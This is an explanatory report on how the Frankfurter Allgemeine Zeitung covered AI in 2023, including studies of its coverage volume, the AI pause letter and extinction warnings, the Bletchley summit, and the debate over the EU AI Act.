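# How the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung covered AI risk and regulation in 2023

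## The newspaper and its reporting on ChatGPT in the economy

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) is a liberal-conservative daily newspaper from Frankfurt. It first appeared on 1 November 1949, and many regard it as Germany's newspaper of record. It endorsed the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party in the 2013 federal election, but it also publishes writers who disagree with it. The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has learned from large amounts of text to predict text, which allows it to produce text. In 2023 the FAZ printed hundreds of articles on AI. Its journalists and guest writers discussed how the technology would affect firms and jobs, warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, the European Union's planned AI law, and what a language model is.

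A group of publishers runs the FAZ jointly, without a single editor-in-chief. In 2023 there were four, including Berthold Kohler, Jürgen Kaube and Carsten Knop, so there is less reason to expect one editorial line on a new subject like AI than at a paper with one chief. The main sections are politics, economy and feuilleton, and the economy section labels its digital economy pages D:ECONOMY.

Feuilleton is the German name for a newspaper's culture and ideas section. It publishes reviews and long arguments about history, science and politics, and is well respected within the paper. Frank Schirrmacher, a literary scholar with a doctorate on Kafka, joined the FAZ's feuilleton in 1985 and was one of the paper's publishers from 1994 until his death in 2014.

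The FAZ also prints guest contributions, opinion articles by outside authors that do not state the newspaper's own view. These can be very influential. In December 1999 Angela Merkel, then general secretary of the Christian Democrats, used an article in the FAZ to blame the former chancellor Helmut Kohl for the party's donations scandal and to urge a new course. Two months later the party's leader, Wolfgang Schäuble, stepped down, and Merkel succeeded him. Much of what the FAZ printed on AI in 2023 was written by outside authors, so it matters who signed an article.

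The Fazit-Stiftung, a foundation, owns 93.7 percent of the company. Its members choose their own successors, and its statute requires them to pick people who can guarantee the paper's independence. In practice, the members are current or former chief executives, company owners, board members and corporate lawyers. The FAZ's circulation was in long-term decline in 2023. It fell from about 409,000 in 2001 to 256,000 in 2016, and to roughly 164,000 print and 72,000 digital copies by 2026.

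### What the FAZ wrote about

German newsrooms suddenly began covering AI much more. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from the federal agency for civic education, covers the 34 print and online news outlets with the largest market share. Together they ran about 113 articles on AI a month in 2022, then 365 in January 2023 and 674 in May.

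The best numbers on the FAZ itself come from Grittmann, Brink and Kann (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im medialen Diskurs*. They collected articles published by nine German media outlets between 1 December 2022 and 30 November 2023, and included the FAZ because it ranks in surveys among the titles that Germans especially trust. They searched databases for keywords in headlines and opening paragraphs, then manually selected the articles that devoted at least a third of their length to AI. Articles that appeared both in print and online were counted once. Of the 2,217 articles that remained, the FAZ published 585, more than a quarter, followed by the Süddeutsche Zeitung with 351.

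Human coders then sorted each article by its occasion, the event or development that prompted it. The first two columns of figures below are the percentages that Grittmann and colleagues report. The last column converts the FAZ's percentages back into numbers of articles.

| Occasion | FAZ | All nine media | FAZ articles (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI industry: products, people, business figures | 30.6% | 23.5% | 179 |
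| Use of AI in a particular field | 26.5% | 25.7% | 155 |
| Opinions on AI, mostly on risks and opportunities | 26.0% | 26.9% | 152 |
| Political demands, debates and decisions | 6.8% | 10.1% | 40 |
| Protests and lawsuits | 2.9% | 2.4% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI | 1.9% | 3.3% | 11 |
| Research on AI models | 1.7% | 2.8% | 10 |
| Other | 3.6% | 5.2% | 21 |

The FAZ's tilt towards the industry is a little stronger than the table suggests, because the FAZ's own articles raise the average. Without them, the industry share of the other eight media falls to about 21 percent. Only tagesschau.de, the news site of the public broadcaster ARD, had a higher share than the FAZ (44 percent). At the left-wing taz, it was under 9 percent. These differences are not very surprising, since Grittmann and colleagues chose their nine titles partly on the assumption that a paper with business readers will look more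 closely at companies and markets, and will judge regulation more from the companies' side.

The low figure for politics is easier to misread because it is a share of a large total. Only the magazine Focus gave politics a smaller share, but 6.8 percent of the FAZ's 585 articles is about 40, as many as the Süddeutsche Zeitung printed and more than any of the other seven publications. Readers who followed AI policy in the FAZ therefore had plenty of material, though it sat among a great deal of company news. The categories also overlap. The coders filed expert statements and journalists' commentaries on risk under opinions, and many of those were probably about regulation too. The count ends on 30 November 2023, about a week before the EU's institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act, so it excludes anything the FAZ wrote about the deal.

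Coverage across the nine media came in waves. One was set off by the late-March letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT fell in the same weeks. The FAZ's output reached new highs in November, the month of the upheaval over OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Grittmann and colleagues also used software to count how often certain names and words appeared. Business accounted for 67 percent of the mentions, politics for 18 and science for 13. OpenAI and Altman alone made up almost a fifth. The share for business was exceptionally high in the FAZ, mainly because of general words such as "company" and "entrepreneur", and the software found no non-governmental organisations there. However, it searched only for general terms and names the researchers had listed beforehand, so an unlisted organisation could still have appeared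 in the newspaper.

Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence*, examined 905 articles from ten German newspapers and magazines and counted only people whom the articles quoted, leaving out companies and products. The German press wrote mostly about companies, but by this count it quoted scientists about as often as entrepreneurs. People with hands-on experience of building AI, often at companies, still featured more than those who study how the technology works. The FAZ was not one of the ten titles, so whether these findings hold for it is an open question.

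### Jobs, skills and the gap between firms

Work was the part of the economic debate closest to ordinary readers. Grittmann and colleagues read the articles on social justice more closely (600 of the 2,217 touched on it, many in only a sentence or two) and found a recurring assumption that AI would inevitably replace workers. Some writers thought academics and translators were most at risk, others cashiers and dishwashers. Der Spiegel ran a forecast that out of 100 people in an affected job, ten would earn far more, 60 would carry on much as before, and 30 would only find work below their qualifications. Further training got the most space as a remedy, while demands that employees have a say in how their firms use AI got very little.

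Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the federal government, wrote about AI and the shortage of skilled workers in a guest contribution of 14 November 2023. The economics ministry had already suggested in 2022, in a paper that Grittmann and colleagues cite, that a shortage of skilled workers and unemployment could exist side by side, because AI changes which skills employers need. The ministry expected highly qualified people to feel the effects most. If the ministry is right, a government needs to know whether the people who lose their jobs to AI can fill the vacancies, as well as how many jobs AI destroys.

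Patrick Glauner, a professor of artificial intelligence at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Bavaria, wrote about ChatGPT at universities in a guest article for the FAZ on 17 October. He also wrote for the paper about the AI Act. In the press as a whole, 7.1 percent of the articles that dealt with uses of AI were mainly about education, compared with 5.3 percent about work and 9.5 percent about companies and administration.

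Holger Schmidt, who covers the digital economy for the FAZ, focused on competitiveness. On 10 October he described a gap between large and small firms and illustrated it with two survey figures, 86 and 34 percent. How well these figures support his point depends on who answered the survey. Schmidt credits an MIT report, very probably *Laying the foundation for data- and AI-led growth*. MIT Technology Review Insights (2023) had announced that report five days earlier, and it thanks two executives whom Schmidt quotes, Jon Francis of General Motors and Yemi Oshinnaiye of the US Transportation Security Administration, for their time.

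If so, the respondents were 600 chief information officers, chief technology officers, chief data officers and other technology leaders from around the world, all at large companies or large public bodies. A "small" firm in this sample is small only compared with companies such as General Motors. It is probably much larger than the family-owned machine builder with 80 employees that a German reader may have pictured, so the survey is weak evidence either way about firms of that size.

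MIT Technology Review Insights is a custom publishing division, although the name MIT also suggests a university laboratory. It produced the report in partnership with Databricks, which sells data and AI software and whose chief information officer was one of the interviewees. The publisher describes the research as editorially independent, and there is no particular reason to doubt the count, but technology chiefs tend to be optimistic about technology. Of those surveyed, 46 percent expected to raise their AI budgets by more than a quarter within a year.

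The FAZ also published criticism of the AI industry. Grittmann and colleagues complain that German media mostly blamed job losses on technological progress as such and seldom on the employers who decide how to use it. One of their few counterexamples is a FAZ article of 19 June 2023, which included the observation that when a machine stands at the end of a chain of decisions, the power really lies with the machine's owners. Another article, of 6 May, harshly criticised the universal basic income that people in Silicon Valley like to propose as compensation for lost jobs, treating it as a way to keep AI a black box while creating a new dependent class. An article of 5 April criticised OpenAI for using highly personal data to develop ChatGPT. In October the paper reported on authors who objected that AI companies had used their books without asking. The study identifies these articles by date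 alone, so it is unclear which are by staff and which by guests.

The study has a slant. The Otto Brenner Stiftung, the research foundation of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, funded and published it, and the study focused on social justice from the start. In its press release, the Otto Brenner Stiftung (2025) passes on the researchers' advice that journalists should do more to question the promise that AI can solve humanity's problems. This slant does not make the counts wrong, but it helps to explain why the close reading covered social inequality and not, for example, productivity.

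### Which articles are still open to readers

Most of what the FAZ printed about AI in 2023 is now behind its paywall. Readers without a subscription depend on copies, reprints, translations and press digests, which are an unrepresentative selection. Professors and research institutes have a reason to put their guest contributions online, but hardly anyone has a reason to preserve a short report on Microsoft's quarterly results, even though such reports belong to the industry coverage that made up almost a third of the total. The articles by Schnitzer, Glauner and Schmidt are three of some 585, and all date from five weeks in the autumn.

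Lüders and colleagues had to leave out the FAZ and the Süddeutsche Zeitung because of database restrictions and a lack of time and staff. They name this as a limitation, since both papers are influential. Grittmann and colleagues include the FAZ, but they classify articles by what prompted them. Their tables don't show how many of the roughly 152 opinion pieces and assessments in the FAZ were hopeful about AI and how many were alarmed.

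## Warnings of catastrophe, from the pause letter to the Bletchley summit

Four events in 2023 brought the idea that AI could end in catastrophe into the general press. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, published the pause letter. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, announced that he had left Google. The extinction statement, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, followed on 30 May, and in November governments held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. A full copy of the FAZ's news report on the pause letter is freely available. No such copy of a FAZ article on the other three events has been found, so readers without a subscription cannot tell how the paper covered them.

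### The FAZ's report on the pause letter

In a letter dated 22 March 2023, FLI asked all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. On 29 March the letter had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Perrigo's Time article *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023).

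The FAZ's report, *Gruppe um Elon Musk* ("Group around Elon Musk"), ran in the digital pages of the paper's online economy section. The surviving copy has no byline or date. The FAZ probably published it on 29 or 30 March, because it reports more than 1,000 signatories, and by 31 March Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number above 1,800.

Under the headline, the FAZ announces a dramatic warning that culminates in a question: should we risk losing control of our civilisation? This is the last of four questions in the letter, after ones about machines flooding us with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might one day replace us. The FAZ prints all four further down, in the original order, and remarks that the stakes rise with each one. Moving the last question to the top is normal newspaper practice, and the letter builds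 towards it anyway.

The rest of the article is mostly quotation. The article reports that FLI wanted a public and verifiable pause, new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, and a system of audits and certification, but did not want to halt AI development as a whole. It does not mention that FLI wanted labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

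The FAZ's headline is about Musk, but the article also names the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Evan Sharp of Pinterest, then the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Grady Booch, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Including the scientists is useful because it shows that the worry had support among people who know the technology well.

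The FAZ introduces Max Tegmark as a physicist who teaches at MIT. It does not mention that he is also the president of FLI, so he was not an outside expert supporting the letter. The paper describes FLI only as an American think tank. Reuters added that Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI and that, according to Tegmark, Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The FAZ also has no caveat about the signatures, whereas Perrigo noted that Time could not confirm that all of them were genuine and that the name of OpenAI's Sam Altman had appeared on the list and then disappeared.

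The background section is good. It explains that ChatGPT surprised many specialists too, and that OpenAI, with Microsoft's money, was one of many developers of huge language models. Alphabet, Meta, Chinese universities and Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, were also building them. The FAZ does not discuss whether a pause would have affected the German company. It does describe the technical question behind the letter, which is how capable these systems might become if developers simply kept making them bigger, with more computing power and data.

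The FAZ's German text is less good at explaining why that should frighten anyone. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) describes the fear behind the letter as one of unexpected behaviour emerging in powerful systems, combined with objectives that do not match what people want. Both ideas nearly disappear in the German. The letter warned of black-box models "with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow without anyone having planned them, but the FAZ replaced those words with an ellipsis. FLI also listed eight qualities that research should aim for, including "aligned", the field's term for a system whose goals match human intentions. The FAZ translates it as "abgestimmter", which Germans would more readily use for matching colours or coordinated timetables, and does not explain it. The choice is forgivable because there was no obvious everyday German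 word, but few readers can have guessed what it meant.

The FAZ explains that "black box" means often nobody can trace why a huge language model gave exactly the answer it did. That is correct, but milder than the letter's complaint that not even the creators of these systems can "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. A bank customer who can't find out why software turned down a loan also has a black-box problem, but not one that threatens civilisation. The FAZ's German is harsher than the English on one point. FLI asked for "a stepping back" from the race to ever larger models, but the FAZ has it asking for the race to stop.

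So FAZ readers knew that eminent people feared a loss of control, but very little about how it might happen. They had to decide whether to take the fear seriously mainly by considering who had expressed it.

In the regional daily Nürnberger Nachrichten, Alexander Jungkunz compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's ballad, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. He added that this time no old master is in sight to end the spell. The FAZ's report is restrained by comparison. Nearly all of its alarming language is quoted, apart from the word "dramatic", which the paper uses twice in its own voice.

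The FAZ quotes no critic and does not mention the AI Act. The lack of critics is easy to excuse. Some of the sharpest objections came out only between 31 March and 3 April, and Perrigo, writing at about the same time as the FAZ, quoted only the letter and two people who had signed it. Omitting the AI Act is odder for a German newspaper. Readers who know that the EU had already been working on the law for two years would see FLI's call for regulators, audits and certification rather differently.

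### Why the signatories signed

FLI drafted the letter and approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry for signatures weeks before publishing it. The FAZ's opening lines attributed the warning to well-known entrepreneurs and AI experts. Further down, the paper referred to "the authors" without naming them, and many readers must have assumed that they were Bengio, Russell and the other signatories.

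For a course at MIT in the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec tried to find out what the signatories of the pause letter actually thought. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

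Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it.

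They all believed that AI was moving too fast. Several blamed competition between companies more than the people working there, and they hoped that a public statement would reach developers, regulators or ordinary citizens. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies a way to justify being careful. Alan Winfield thought a thousand signatures would change nothing, but he expected a good deal from regulators. Their worries included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power and damage to the environment.

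Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, addressed the question at the top of the FAZ's report more directly. Developers usually release software, watch what goes wrong and revise it. With AI, Rosman saw at least one possible future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". The FAZ's account leaves out this step in the argument, which matters because not being able to explain a system is tolerable as long as people can still correct it afterwards.

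The 37 contributions are too few to support strong conclusions. MIT is overrepresented, and people who felt uneasy about having signed may have been especially keen to explain themselves, or especially reluctant to. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the small sample and its bias. We also learn nothing from their interviews about most of the people the FAZ named. Bengio, for one, signed the much starker extinction statement two months later. Still, the study shows that the number of signatories was a poor guide to how many experts feared losing control of civilisation.

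This counts only a little against the FAZ. Nobody had done these interviews yet in March, and anyone who signs a letter with that question in it should expect newspapers to quote it. Still, if the FAZ had called one or two signatories, it would probably have heard some of the same doubts.

### Objections to a pause, and Germans who wanted one

Reporters could call signatories and supporters of the pause letter in Germany. Holger Hoos, an AI professor, backed the six-month pause and explained why in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*. He wanted to use the time to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. He thought a longer pause would have been better for debate but was unrealistic, and that the important thing was that the appeal had started a public discussion. Struckman and Kupiec heard similar views.

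EFDPO's *6-month pause for AI development* (2023) reported that Thomas Spaeing, chairman of the BvD, the German association of data protection officers, also signed the pause letter. His statement repeats FLI's sentence about an out-of-control race almost word for word. His bracketed additions concern testing and risk management, which one would expect a data protection officer to find lacking.

The fullest German case against the letter came from Urs Gasser, who works on the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich, in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). Gasser argued that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide, and that six months was too short to put the proposed rules into effect. He also thought the letter's talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, distracted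 from products already on the market, and that its talk of GPT-4's successors distracted from the misinformation and bias ChatGPT was already spreading. He wanted people to use what already existed, such as the OECD's AI principles, which come with more than 400 tools for applying them, and a 70-page American guideline on detecting and managing bias. He also wanted to ban some uses, such as autonomous weapons. For all other uses, he wanted requirements that rise with the risk, and he thought the EU was right to pursue this approach.

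The enforcement objection is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against FLI's proposal, since only a few companies were building models of this size. Even so, Benjamin Kuipers, a University of Michigan computer scientist who had signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. Gasser's other argument has a gap. He granted that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable, helpful, honest and harmless. FLI wanted the six months to work on that problem, and a guideline on bias doesn't help much with it.

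Some researchers whose work FLI had cited also objected. The letter cited twelve pieces of research, including a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited FLI's supporters, while AI was already harming people. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her own cited paper that present-day AI could influence decisions on climate change and nuclear war, and she pointed out that AI does not need human-level intelligence to do so.

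Tegmark replied that citing someone means only that they support the sentence in question, and that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention. His point about citations is fair, but it does not address Mitchell's more practical complaint that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. A moratorium needs a measurable threshold, and FLI gave no number. The FAZ repeated the phrase as it stood. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter and defended its attention to unlikely but devastating events.

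The FAZ did publish a more sceptical view that spring, in an interview with Christoph Meinel, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. Spies (2023) quotes from it in English in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*. Meinel wished that Germans would first put their energy into building AI systems, so that they could speak from experience. He thought they tend instead to work through the risks in theory and then believe they can already settle everything by regulation. He considered it too early for that, because AI was too new and too complex for anyone to foresee its consequences. Spies, a German lawyer in Washington, presents this as a view on the moratorium, but the words he quotes are about regulation in general and do not mention a pause. They are also Meinel's opinion, not the paper's.

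Meinel and FLI both thought that nobody understood this technology well enough. Meinel wanted to build first and regulate later, while FLI wanted to stop building until people understood more. Which of them is right depends largely on whether mistakes could still be corrected, the question Rosman raised.

Spies calls the German reaction "muted" overall. No German politician had called for a moratorium when he wrote in April. The public debate was more about homework and exams, and some people worried that a pause would give competitors outside Europe an advantage.

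### Hinton, the extinction statement and Bletchley

Hinton's departure from Google gave the warnings a prominent spokesman. He said he had left so he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he feared convincing fake images and texts, job losses, and machines that become smarter than people, a development he had until recently thought was 30 to 50 years away or more. He did not want scientists to scale AI up further before they knew whether they could control it, which is close to what FLI had asked for in March.

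In Germany, the political monthly Blätter linked the danger to the prospect of fast profits, which it argued had taken AI research out of democratic control and shaped its questions to suit powerful interests. It was also unimpressed by a comparison circulating online between AI developers and the builders of Florence cathedral, who began work in 1296 without knowing how they would construct the dome.

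The extinction statement of 30 May was a single sentence, in which the signatories asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among them, alongside Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the signatories did not describe the risks, or say how to reduce them or who should do it. The brevity probably helped, because most objections to the pause letter had been to its particular demand and reasons, and the statement contained no such specifics. The heads of leading labs could also sign it without promising to do anything differently.

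At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including Germany, the United States and China, signed a joint declaration on AI safety. The UK government (2023) called it a world-first agreement on the opportunities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and South Korea and France were to host the next summits, but a global plan for overseeing AI was still far off, according to Lincoln Daily News' *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*. Participants disagreed about how seriously to take the threat to humanity's existence, a dispute that recurs throughout DW's *AI* (2023), a report from the second day.

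Irene Bertschek, who heads digital economy research at the German economic institute ZEW, found the declaration about as concrete as anyone could expect from so many different countries. In ZEW's *Stakeholders Want to Utilise the Potentials of AI as a General-Purpose Technology*, she took it to mean that those involved wanted to use AI's potential for innovation and growth.

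## The argument over the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. In the last months of negotiations, the FAZ printed guest contributions by a politician taking part in them and by two professors who thought Europe did not need the law.

### The risk classes and the state of the talks

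The Act sets duties according to how much harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The EU bans practices it considers a clear threat to people's safety and rights, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Companies must meet strict requirements to offer high-risk systems, which could seriously affect health, safety or basic rights. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank decide on a loan. The next level down mainly requires openness, so a chatbot's provider has to tell people they are talking to a machine. Verch (2024) explains in *Anspruchsvolle Regeln für vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* that the law changes little for most other software, such as spam filters and video games.

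A system's risk class depends on what people use it for. Verch, who teaches media law in Hamburg, gives the example of a university that grades exams with a system its maker never intended for grading. That use makes the system high-risk, and the university takes on the maker's duties.

Language models fit this scheme badly, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. In 2023 most people called them foundation models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates these models by their capabilities and AI systems by the risks they pose.

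By October 2023 the law was in trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a text. The Council had settled its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The main disputes, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, were over exceptions to the bans, foundation models, and who would enforce the law. Negotiators wanted to finish by the end of the year. In the Bundestag, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) tabled a motion, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, calling on Germany to help make the law friendly to innovation. On 13 October members debated this motion and one from the far-right AfD for almost 70 minutes, then sent both to committee, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

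### Hahn, Glauner and Huber on whether Europe needed the law

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal in the European Parliament, followed the AI Act for her political group as a shadow rapporteur. On 10 October she linked Europe's competitiveness to the law in a guest article for the FAZ. She was still negotiating the text at the time, so the article was also part of the negotiations.

Patrick Glauner, the Deggendorf professor who had earlier written about universities for the paper, replied on 25 October with Marco Huber, an AI professor in Stuttgart. They argued that Europe did not need a "horizontal" AI law, a single law covering AI in every industry.

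Glauner and Huber argued from the laws that already exist for particular sectors. A company that sells medical devices has to show that they are safe, whether or not they contain AI. If AI creates a new danger in medicine, legislators can amend the rules for medical devices and leave alone the industries where nothing has gone wrong. Glauner and Huber also wanted to ban mass surveillance whatever tool people use, since the harm to the person under surveillance is the same.

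Glauner and Huber also doubted that the EU could say what it was regulating. The Commission, the Council and Parliament each defined AI differently, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Synopse der KI-Verordnung* (2023) sets their drafts side by side. The Commission started from a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods, so quite simple software could have counted as AI. The Council's definition was narrower, and Parliament's did not name techniques. Glauner and Huber also cited a study in which 40 percent of the use cases could not be clearly classified.

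The three definitions are the weakest part of this argument. Institutions that are still negotiating usually have different drafts, and the trilogue exists to merge them. The 40 percent figure is more serious. A firm that can't tell whether its product is high-risk will either pay for paperwork it doesn't need or risk a large fine. The figure depends on which draft and which uses the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate for the whole economy. But even half of it would be a lot for a law whose duties depend on the classification.

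The European Commission bases its case for a single law covering AI across sectors on the black-box problem. If nobody can find out why an AI system reached a decision, it may be difficult to tell whether someone was unfairly turned down for a job or a public benefit. The Commission thinks existing law offers some protection, but not enough. A rejected applicant can already sue an employer for discrimination, but that right is of little use if the employer can't reconstruct why the software put her at the bottom of the list. Requiring the developer to document and test the system in advance would help her. The Commission's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a set of questions and answers from December, also lists democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the things the Act should protect.

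This is a good answer for hiring, exams and benefits, where no authority certifies the software before an employer or office uses it. It is much weaker for medical devices and industrial machines, where certification already exists. Glauner and Huber's argument is strongest for those products, so a law limited to hiring, exams and benefits would have addressed much of it.

The final text dealt with their objections unevenly. Its single definition of AI covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions, though the Commission still had to publish guidelines on what that includes. Classification remains difficult, and Verch, who welcomes the law, finds the risk classes confusing, partly because the text does not name all of them. The law also still applies to products that other laws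 already cover. It restricts certain AI surveillance tools but exempts military and national security uses, so it is well short of the general ban that the two professors wanted. Glauner was still a critic in May 2024, when he gave a statement to a Bundestag committee that Verch lists among the objections that the Act would put European firms at a disadvantage.

### Germany, France and Italy on foundation models

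The trilogue stalled on 10 November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, which became public about a week later, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, a Reuters story carried by Inquirer Technology, 2023). Although the paper called this self-regulation mandatory, Euractiv (2023) reported that breaking a code would at first carry no sanctions. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the three governments presented the codes as an interim solution preferable to untested norms.

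Their main argument resembled Glauner and Huber's. As Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* summarises it, the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, so the law should regulate applications. That works well for a credit-scoring program made for one purpose, but a bank or start-up that builds an application on a foundation model usually cannot inspect the model. If the law places all the duties on the firm that builds the application, a small German company may have to answer for faults that only a large American developer could find and fix.

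Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, wrote that the governments had also acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral, which both develop foundation models. He thought the proposal amounted to lofty principles with no checks on compliance. On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the law.

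In an interview on 24 November, Daniel Privitera, who heads KIRA, a Berlin centre that works on AI risks, suggested a middle course. He said Europe should keep strict rules for the strongest models only, and that letting US developers write their own rules would harm Europe (Visser 2023, *AI Act*). The negotiators ended up with something close to this. According to Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, they apparently settled the matter at the first meeting of the final round and then spent the second on police use of biometric surveillance.

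### The December agreement and what Germans made of it

Parliament, Council and Commission reached a political agreement on 8 December after 38 hours of talks. Hahn reported in the FAZ on 12 December that the law would use the OECD's definition of AI and set two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. All providers would have to document their models and publish summaries of the training data. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Hahn doubted that computing power was a good criterion for the upper tier, and she noted that the code of practice meant to spell out the duties was still undefined.

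The threshold in the law is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single calculations on numbers. It measures the total computation used in training, not the speed of the machines. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would pass it in about twelve days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at this level cost tens of millions of euros, so in practice only a handful of companies were affected.

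Hahn had good reason for doubt, because computing power is a crude measure of danger. A well-trained small model may be more capable than an inefficient large one. Still, a developer can calculate the computing power before training starts, whereas nobody could say what the pause letter meant by "more powerful than GPT-4". The law also treats the threshold only as a presumption. Under Article 51, the European Commission can place a model below 10²⁵ in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous small model, but developers have to guess what the Commission will decide.

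The other half of the bargain concerned surveillance. The Council had wanted to let the police sort people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion if these were linked to a specific crime, according to the list Henning published. Parliament seems to have stopped that, but it did not get the complete ban it wanted on facial recognition in public. Verch describes this as a concession in return for its success on foundation models. The police may use the technology in narrowly defined cases, though each country may pass stricter rules. Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch told Henning that the deal had far more bans than the Commission's original draft but also many loopholes. In January, Hahn complained that the Spanish government, which led the talks for the Council, had let the written text depart from the agreement. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that her party objected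 above all to the passages on biometric recognition in public spaces. Hahn and the two professors disagreed about whether an AI law was needed, but both sides wanted tighter limits on surveillance.

German business associations reacted to the agreement within two days, before anyone outside the talks had the final text. Bitkom (2023), the digital industry association, called it a success for show that came at the expense of the economy and society. Its managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, complained that the EU had abandoned the principle of regulating uses and would now regulate general-purpose models as a technology. He liked the idea of codes of practice but thought they covered too little, because most of the requirements were fixed in the law and would be hard to change. Hahn, by contrast, worried that the code was too vague. Both complaints are reasonable, given that the technology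 was changing every few months.

The KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023) was much friendlier. This association of nearly 400 German AI companies welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty. It shared Hahn's doubts about using computing power as a criterion, given the trend towards smaller models, and considered the number of business users in the EU more reliable. It also regretted that the deal did not commit funding to AI research. In June the KI Bundesverband (2023) had accused Parliament of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of new technology. The change of tone is understandable, since on some points the December deal asked for less than Parliament had in June. The association's members also include firms that build on other companies' models, and these firms stood to gain from rules that make the developers share information. The association called a fair division of duties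 between developers and such firms a condition for wide industrial use.

On 17 January 2024 the FAZ's law and tax page published advice for companies on how to prepare, *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Ehle and Kreß, 2024). Kristina Ehle and Stephan Kreß, lawyers at the American firm Morrison Foerster, advised readers to check first whether they used anything that would soon be illegal, because the bans could apply after six months and fines could reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. They expected the duties for general-purpose models to apply after twelve months, and both time estimates turned out to be right.

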